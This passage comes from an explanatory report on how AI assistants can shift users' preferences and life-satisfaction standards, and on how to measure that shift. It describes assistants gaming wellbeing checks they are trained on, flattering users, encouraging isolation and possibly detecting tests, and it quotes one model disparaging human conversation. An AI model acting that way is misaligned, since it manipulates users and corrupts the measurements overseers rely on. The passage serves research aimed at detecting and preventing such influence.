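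One could object that the numbers leave out what matters, such as whether Bob now believes falsehoods. Carroll and colleagues agree but doubt that developers could ever include everything relevant. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably well without solving the problem.

### A limit on preference change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose to limit how much an AI system may change a person instead of deciding which version of the person is right. They compare the person's expected preferences at each time t with those under a baseline, such as minimal intervention by the system. If Δ(t) is the distance between the two, the system must satisfy

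Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t

where B is a budget for the total influence and δ is meant to limit its speed.

Suppose that without the chatbot, friendship would make up 50% of how the man judges his life. With it, the share is 45% after one month, 40% after two and 35% after three. These shares differ from 50% by 5, 10 and 15 points, which add up to 30. If the limit on the total were 25 points, the chatbot would exceed it in the third month.

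As written, the formula for speed limits the distance from the baseline, so if δ were 15 points, the whole drop could happen overnight. To limit speed, it would have to cap the change in that distance from one month to the next. The total also keeps growing for as long as there is any distance from the baseline, even if that distance has stopped changing, so the budget penalizes lasting influence more than brief influence.

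More fundamentally, a limit on the amount of change ignores its direction. Compared with no counseling, a good counselor might change the patient's priorities more than the chatbot changes the man's. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline open for this reason, and suggest that an AI tutor, for example, might be compared with a human one. They also accept that a baseline of no intervention is wrong for someone who would otherwise face addiction or discrimination. Still, a limit could give users and their families time to notice a change before it has gone far, and people who disagree about which standard is right could agree on a limit.

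Kanwal and Tran add further constraints. One, which they call reflective endorsement, limits how dissatisfied the person may be when looking back. But they judge this by the person's preferences at the end of the period, so the contented chatbot user's case would satisfy it. Two others would protect him more. The system should not increase the factual errors that shape his preferences, and it should favor keeping his options open when his preferences are uncertain.

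### Preferences about one's own preferences

People also have preferences about their own preferences, which Franklin and colleagues call meta-preferences. Their example is people who have racist or sexist instincts and wish they did not. They separately discuss preference-change preferences, which are about how one's preferences form. The chatbot user might not mind needing his friends less if he had decided on it himself, but might object if the change came from a product he used for company.

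Such preferences could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. Diana may want to become someone who enjoys exercise, while Bob doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can represent these preferences only indirectly, because its reward functions evaluate the system's actions, not the change from one cognitive state to another.

An assistant could ask about these wishes at the start, for instance whether a user wants help accepting his social life or improving it. But a system that can change what people want may also change what they want to want, so in July the man may say he is glad to have become less demanding. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. Someone who vaguely wishes to be more sociable may have good reasons for staying at home.

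### What makes an influence legitimate

Since none of these standards settles every case, it makes sense to look at how the change came about as well as where it led.

The two cases may differ in consent. The patient may have asked a counselor to help her come to terms with her injury, but the chatbot user asked for company, and nobody asked whether he wanted to expect less of his friends. Even explicit consent has limits, because in January he could not know what holding his July standard would be like, and if he consents in July, the chatbot's influence may be the reason.

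Franklin and colleagues cite the view that unconscious preference change interferes with autonomy because people cannot correctly understand why they have the resulting preferences. A counselor's methods will usually still work if she explains them. But a man who had stopped inviting his friends might start again if he learned that his chatbot had been lowering his expectations. Training can favor replies that lower expectations even if no one intends it, so a company would have to look for such a shift before it could tell users about it.

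**Reversibility.** If a new treatment could restore the patient's mobility, she could give mobility more weight again. The man could also return to his old standard, but after a year of silence he may not get his friends back. Influence that gradually damages something outside a person's mind, such as a friendship, therefore calls for extra care. This does not justify a general ban on lasting change, since people who learn to read cannot go back to seeing letters as mere shapes.

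Franklin and colleagues describe guidance against "sludge", meaning methods of changing behavior that serve whoever designed them rather than the person affected. A company that charges a monthly fee gains when a user prefers its chatbot to his friends, whether or not he is better off. Counselors charge for their time too, so profit alone does not make an influence illegitimate. Influence is more worrying when the company would earn just as much from a change that left the user worse off, because it would then have no financial reason to stop.

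The same fall in expectations could be legitimate for another user. A housebound 90-year-old man who has outlived his friends might choose a companion chatbot, understand how it affects him, and stop wishing for visits that nobody is left to make. He would resemble the fox more closely than the younger man does, and we would have much less reason to object.

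## Measuring wellbeing when the AI system influences the answers

A company can't decide how to respond to a change in its users' standards until it knows that those standards have changed. Suppose it is about to release a new version of an assistant that remembers past conversations. It wants to find out whether using this version for three months makes people more satisfied with their lives or only leads them to rate their lives higher. Researchers can combine random assignment with the extra questions from health research, but they have to start before people use the assistant, because they can't collect those initial answers later.

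### A study plan

The researchers recruit people who have never used the assistant and question them before they begin. They then randomly assign each person to the new version, an older version or no assistant. Everyone fills in the same questionnaire after six weeks and three months, and once more after a further two weeks without any assistant. The questionnaire has several items on each topic, and people rate the same vignettes each time. After three months, an outside research institute also gives a then-test, which asks people to rate how they were at the start.

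| Part of the plan | Explanation of a higher score that it rules out or makes less likely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random group with no assistant | Changes that would have happened anyway, such as the end of winter | A change of standard that the assistant causes |
| Random group with the older version | The novelty of having any assistant | A change of standard that both versions cause |
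| Baseline before first use | Users who were more satisfied, or more generous raters, to begin with | Anything that changes after the baseline |
| Same vignettes each time | More generous use of the whole scale | A more generous standard for one's own life only |
| Several items per topic | A new reading of one or two questions | A shift that moves all the items together |
| Then-test by an outside party | A changed standard, or a wish to please the company | Errors of memory |
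| Follow-up after two weeks without use | A good mood just after a conversation | A change of standard that lasts |

The group with no assistant is hard to maintain because participants can easily switch to other assistants. In their abstention experiment, Zhao and colleagues blocked 36 assistant websites, checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device, and paid people $40 a week to abstain. Even so, only 81% of those who finished the 14-day program had complied fully. The group with the older version is easier to run. If the two versions look the same, participants also can't tell which one they have, so neither group has more reason to report an improvement.

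Zhao and colleagues point out that people with no experience of AI assistants are becoming scarce. Those who have used another company's product may already have changed their standards. Zhao and colleagues also found that giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had held their ChatGPT accounts longer. A study of new users could therefore miss effects that take years to build up. A company could add a second study in which long-term users stop using AI for a while.

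Sprangers and colleagues advise researchers to choose vignettes about situations that participants know, and to anchor a then-test to a moment they will remember. Signing up for an assistant is much less memorable than an operation, so researchers might conduct the first survey as a long interview to make it easier to remember. Sprangers and colleagues also suggest measuring how much each person wants to make a good impression, then checking whether those who want it most show the largest gap between their original ratings and their later ratings of the same period.

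None of these checks can show by itself that the meaning of an answer has changed, so Sprangers and colleagues recommend also asking some participants open interview questions about why they answered as they did. They also recommend registering the analysis in advance. This is especially important when a company studies its own product, because the plan produces several estimates of the same effect and the company will prefer some of them.

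### How many people the study needs

The number of people needed in each group, or arm, is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the effect, and d is the size of the effect. For a shift of 0.20, close to the median recalibration in patients, this gives about 390 people per arm, or nearly 1,200 for the three arms.

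About 390 people per arm have to finish the study, so more have to start it. Zhao and colleagues lost 20% of their participants by the end of the experiment, and at that rate each arm would have to start with about 490. Zhang and colleagues kept only 37% of their Character.AI users for a year, which would raise the starting number to about 1,050 per arm. If 19% of the group with no assistant used one anyway and shifted as much as the people given one, a true difference of 0.20 would shrink to about 0.16, and about 590 per arm would have to finish. If people's first and last vignette ratings correlate at 0.6, adjusting for the first reduces the required number by 36%, from 390 to about 250 per arm.

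Smaller groups of users are much harder to study:

| What the study should detect | People per arm |
|---|---|
| An average shift of 0.20 | 390 |
| An average shift of 0.10 | 1,570 |
| A shift of 0.20 within a tenth of users | 3,900 |
| A shift of 0.20 within 2% of users | 19,600 |
| A shift of 1.0 in 2% of users, visible only in the overall average | 39,000 |

In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable. At that rate, a study arm of 390 people would include about eight. Even if their standards changed drastically, the average would move by only 0.02, and the company could truthfully report that it had found no significant shift.

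If the researchers knew who the vulnerable users were, they could recruit them directly and detect a shift of 1.0 with fewer than 20 per arm. They could start with people who seem likely to be at risk, such as those who live alone or have recently lost a partner. There is some evidence that a person's initial state matters, since more anxious patients showed somewhat more recalibration in the insomnia trials that Verdam and colleagues reanalyzed. But a system trained on ratings may find a susceptible group that no researcher has thought of. To allow for this, a company could add one or two vignettes to a very large survey. Facebook has surveyed 100,000 people about a single ranking change, so a large company could run a survey of this size, though most universities could not.

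Tests that compare questionnaire items also need large samples. Verdam and colleagues used three datasets of between 89 and 163 people each, and calculated that their overall test had only a 37% to 55% chance of detecting medium-sized shifts.

### How an assistant could spoil the checks

In many hospital studies, treatment ends before patients answer the final questionnaire, but an AI assistant keeps talking to its users between surveys, often about the topics the surveys cover.

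The then-test is the easiest check to spoil. Suppose a woman rates her life at 5 in January and 6 in April, and her standard has not changed. Her assistant has told her every week how far she has come, and she now remembers January as a 3. The then-test shows a gain of three points instead of one and wrongly suggests that she has become two points stricter. Having an outside institute ask the question doesn't help, because her memory changed before the interview.

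This requires an assistant that keeps a record of earlier conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues reset the chat history after every conversation, so their sycophantic chatbot could not remind people of earlier ones. Newer systems can, such as the stress-support chatbot tested in *MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026). Before each session, it received a summary of all the user's previous conversations, including how the user's emotions had changed. Such summaries may be accurate and useful. To find out whether they alter people's memories, a company could turn off comments about progress for a randomly chosen half of users and compare the two groups' then-tests.

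Vignettes can fail in two ways. If the assistant has often discussed people like the widow in a vignette, a user may see more good in the widow's life and rate it 6 instead of 4, without changing how she judges her own. Researchers who used the vignette to correct the user's rating of her own life would then wrongly subtract two points. The assistant may also tell a user that *for her*, after such a hard year, an ordinary week is a triumph. If she then rates her own life more generously but the widow's as before, the vignettes will not show the shift.

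Researchers can guard against the first problem by keeping the vignettes secret and searching the conversations for similar cases. They can also save some vignettes for the final survey. Nobody will have rated these before, but random assignment makes the groups comparable, so a difference between the groups' ratings still suggests that the assistant has changed how people judge such lives. The interviews are probably the best check for the second problem, since a user may explain that she was judging her week by what she had been through.

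The assistant's vocabulary can also affect how people understand the questions. In a study by Shimgekar and colleagues, half of the participants had a chatbot that talked about their sleep, activity and heart rate. Words about the body and health made up 1.76% of these participants' own writing, compared with 1.45% in the other group. Some of this difference may only come from people repeating the chatbot's words. But someone who has learned to think of stress as showing up in her heart rate may answer a question about feeling overwhelmed differently than before.

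An assistant can also influence who answers and when. If it offers the survey at the end of a pleasant conversation, people are likely to be in a better mood than usual when they answer. If unhappy users leave, average reported satisfaction rises even if nobody's life has improved. The outside institute should therefore send the surveys on fixed dates, including to people who have quit. Zhang and colleagues included quitters, who made up 108 of the 439 people in their second survey.

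### Keeping the checks out of training

A company that finds a shift may want to train the assistant not to cause it, perhaps by rewarding high life ratings and subtracting a penalty whenever users' vignette ratings rise. The assistant would then score best by getting users to rate their own lives more generously but not anyone else's, as in the example of the hard year. The vignettes would stop showing a shift even though users' standards kept changing. Rewarding improvement on the then-test would be worse, because the assistant could earn the reward by making users' pasts sound bleak.

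Choosing between finished versions also weakens a check, though more slowly. Suppose a company tests 20 versions that all shift users' standards by the same amount, each with 390 users and its own control group. By chance, the version with the smallest measured shift will look about 0.13 standard deviations better than it is. The company would need to retest that version on new people, preferably with new vignettes.

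If the checks are kept out of training, the company may learn that its assistant lowers people's expectations but have no direct way to train this out. It has to work out which behavior is responsible, which could take months, while the assistant continues to influence its users. The company also pays for careful measurements but doesn't use them in training, the one process that could apply them to every conversation.

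As a compromise, the company can train the assistant on one set of checks while an outside institute holds a second set that the company never sees. If results improve on the first set but not the second, the assistant has learned to satisfy the checks it was trained on. Keeping a second set costs more, and the set becomes less independent each time the company acts on its results. It still seems worth the expense, because a company that trains on all its checks can no longer tell a real improvement from a spoiled measurement.

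### Behavior and reports from other people

Some measures don't depend on the user's own rating. Researchers can count how often a person sees friends, goes to work or finishes a course. If these counts come from records, response shift can't affect them directly, because they don't rely on the person's inner standard. People's own accounts of their behavior are less reliable. After the abstention experiment, for example, people reported a lasting fall in their AI use, but ChatGPT records did not confirm it.

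Behavior doesn't show how a person's life feels to them. Counting hours spent with others would not have detected the lower satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found. A man can also see his friends every week out of duty. And if a company rewarded an assistant for the number of visits, the assistant could increase visits while making friendships worse.

Friends and relatives can say whether someone seems happier, more irritable or harder to reach. The assistant has not spent three months talking to them, so it has had less chance to change their standards. But those standards can still shift, and Sprangers and colleagues extended the definition of response shift to include ratings of other people. A wife who has seen her husband through a depression may come to regard any calm evening as a good one. Some relatives will use the same assistant, and others will adopt the user's new opinions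 through conversation. Relatives also can't see private feelings, and they have less to observe when a user withdraws from people. They are probably most useful for answering specific questions, such as whether the user called this month or canceled a visit.

### Heart rate and a wearable ring

The study by Shimgekar and colleagues shows that physiological measures are far from measuring wellbeing, even though they seem to avoid the problem of standards because a heart rate of 80 means the same thing in January and April. For four weeks, 60 adults from a university community talked to a chatbot every other day about something stressful. The 30 in the treatment group wore a ring that recorded their sleep, activity and heart rate, and their chatbot received this information. The other 30 received no ring from the study, and their chatbot had access only to earlier conversations.

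On a stress questionnaire scored from 0 to 40, the average fell from 23.9 to 20.5 in the ring group and from 22.4 to 21.6 in the other group. The two trends did not differ to a statistically significant degree. The researchers did not assign people to the groups at random, and the study had an 80% chance of detecting a fairly large difference (d = 0.74) but a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The ring group also started with higher stress, so part of its fall may be a return towards the average.

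The questionnaire changed during the study. Participants first filled it in online, and it covered the past month. Later they filled it in right after talking to the chatbot and were told to report how they had felt "recently". Shimgekar and colleagues accept that answering after a conversation may have lowered the scores in both groups. A follow-up some days after the last conversation, as in the plan above, would have avoided this.

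Heart rate averaged 76 beats a minute during conversations, compared with 81 in the hour before and 80 in the hour after. The researchers do not attribute this difference to a calming effect of the chatbot, because people usually sit still while they type and the analysis did not adjust for activity. They also had no heart rate data from the other group.

A sensor score calculated relative to a personal baseline can also change when the baseline does. The ring classifies parts of each day as high stress or high recovery, and the minutes of both rose after the first sessions. Shimgekar and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the ring takes several weeks to establish what is normal for its wearer. Researchers should therefore save the raw readings.

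The chatbot also discussed the ring's readings with the people who wore it, mentioning their activity in 72% of sessions and their sleep in 68%. One participant said the chatbot had made them understand that their stress "showed in my physical metrics". If people learn from the chatbot how stressed their bodies are, their ratings are no longer independent of the sensor, and the two may agree for that reason alone. The readings can also be wrong. Nearly half of the ring group reported problems with the sensor or tracking, such as runs recorded as swimming.

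A better test would give everyone a ring and withhold the readings from the chatbot. Even then, the readings would be weak evidence of whether people's lives were going well. Heart rate rises with joy as well as fear, and earlier research that Shimgekar and colleagues cite found only a weak match between bodily and emotional responses to stress. Sleep and heart rate could help show that a reported improvement has some physical counterpart, but not whether someone finds her work worthwhile or feels close to her sister.

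### Simulated conversations

Another approach examines what the assistant says, without involving real users. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, turned expert proposals and existing tests into 809 criteria, such as whether a model encourages users to reflect on their own reasoning or avoids encouraging isolation. A language model plays a user for up to six turns, trying to make the tested model fail. A second language model then judges whether the tested behavior occurred.

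Across 48,540 conversations, ten models showed the desirable behavior in 68.7% of the tests for it and avoided the harmful behavior in 53.1% of the tests for it. They did especially badly on some criteria that matter for users' standards. They avoided encouraging social isolation in only 23% of the relevant conversations and excessive flattery in 37%. In one conversation, a simulated user complained that a sister had responded to work stress with unwanted advice. When pressed, Gemini 3.7 Flash described itself as a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation". If the findings of Ibrahim and colleagues hold more widely, such remarks could lead users to expect too much of the people close to them.

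The main advantage of this method is that the simulated user has no life to rate, and months of conversation can't lower the judge's standard. A company can also run the tests before release. Experts can submit new criteria, such as one for replies that encourage users to expect less from life.

The judge can be wrong. When several experts reviewed the same conversations, it agreed with the majority in 83% of cases, while pairs of experts agreed with each other in only 44% to 73%, depending on the criterion. Every model failed every test for harmful behavior on one group of criteria, about intruding on users' planning. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues think the scoring needs checking before anyone attributes these failures to the models. The simulated users push for failures, so the results don't show how often these behaviors occur in ordinary use. A model may also detect that it is being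 tested.

The benchmark doesn't measure the wellbeing of the person using the assistant. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say that passing a test of support for agency doesn't show that users become more independent. Six turns are too few for dependence or a changed belief to develop. The criteria also judge replies by experts' standards instead of the user's. This keeps a user's lowered expectations from affecting the scores, but it may penalize a reply that a particular user needed. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues suggest that developers could use the failures in training. That is a sensible use of tests that anyone can inspect, but a company that does it will need other tests to find out whether the assistant has improved in general.

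### What a developer could do about a shift

Suppose the study finds that users of the new version rate their lives 0.30 standard deviations higher than people with no assistant, and rate the vignettes 0.20 higher. The company could correct the score by subtracting the second difference from the first, which leaves a gain of 0.10. This is much better than advertising the 0.30, but it assumes that people judge their own lives and the imaginary ones by the same standard. The correction also adds noise. If the two ratings vary equally and correlate at 0.39, as in the survey by Benjamin and colleagues, detecting a corrected gain of 0.10 takes about 1,900 people per arm, compared with about 175 for the uncorrected 0.30.

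Correction works best for recalibration. If users now rate their lives higher because friendship matters more to them, subtracting the difference amounts to deciding that their old priorities were the right ones. The company should at least report both the corrected and uncorrected figures and say what seems to have changed.

The company could also stop training on the ratings and use them only in studies. This removes the reward for shifting people's standards, and it is the safest first step because it doesn't require knowing the cause. But the assistant keeps the habits it has already learned unless the company retrains it or returns to an earlier version. The company also loses a training signal about how people's lives are going, and if it falls back on engagement or thumbs-up ratings, those may be bad targets too.

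To change the product, the company needs to know what causes the shift. If the researchers suspect that the assistant too often reminds users of people who are worse off, they can remove those reminders for a random half of users. If the difference in vignette ratings then disappears while sleep, relatives' reports and time with friends stay the same, the reminders were probably changing how people rated their lives without doing them much good, and the company can drop them. If people feel worse without the reminders, the choice is harder, and the company could explain the effect to users and let them decide.

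If an assistant raises users' standards by helping them into better jobs, as policy C does in the earlier example, the company should correct the score rather than change the assistant. Users' vignette ratings would fall along with their life ratings, and the corrected score would show a benefit that the raw score had hidden.
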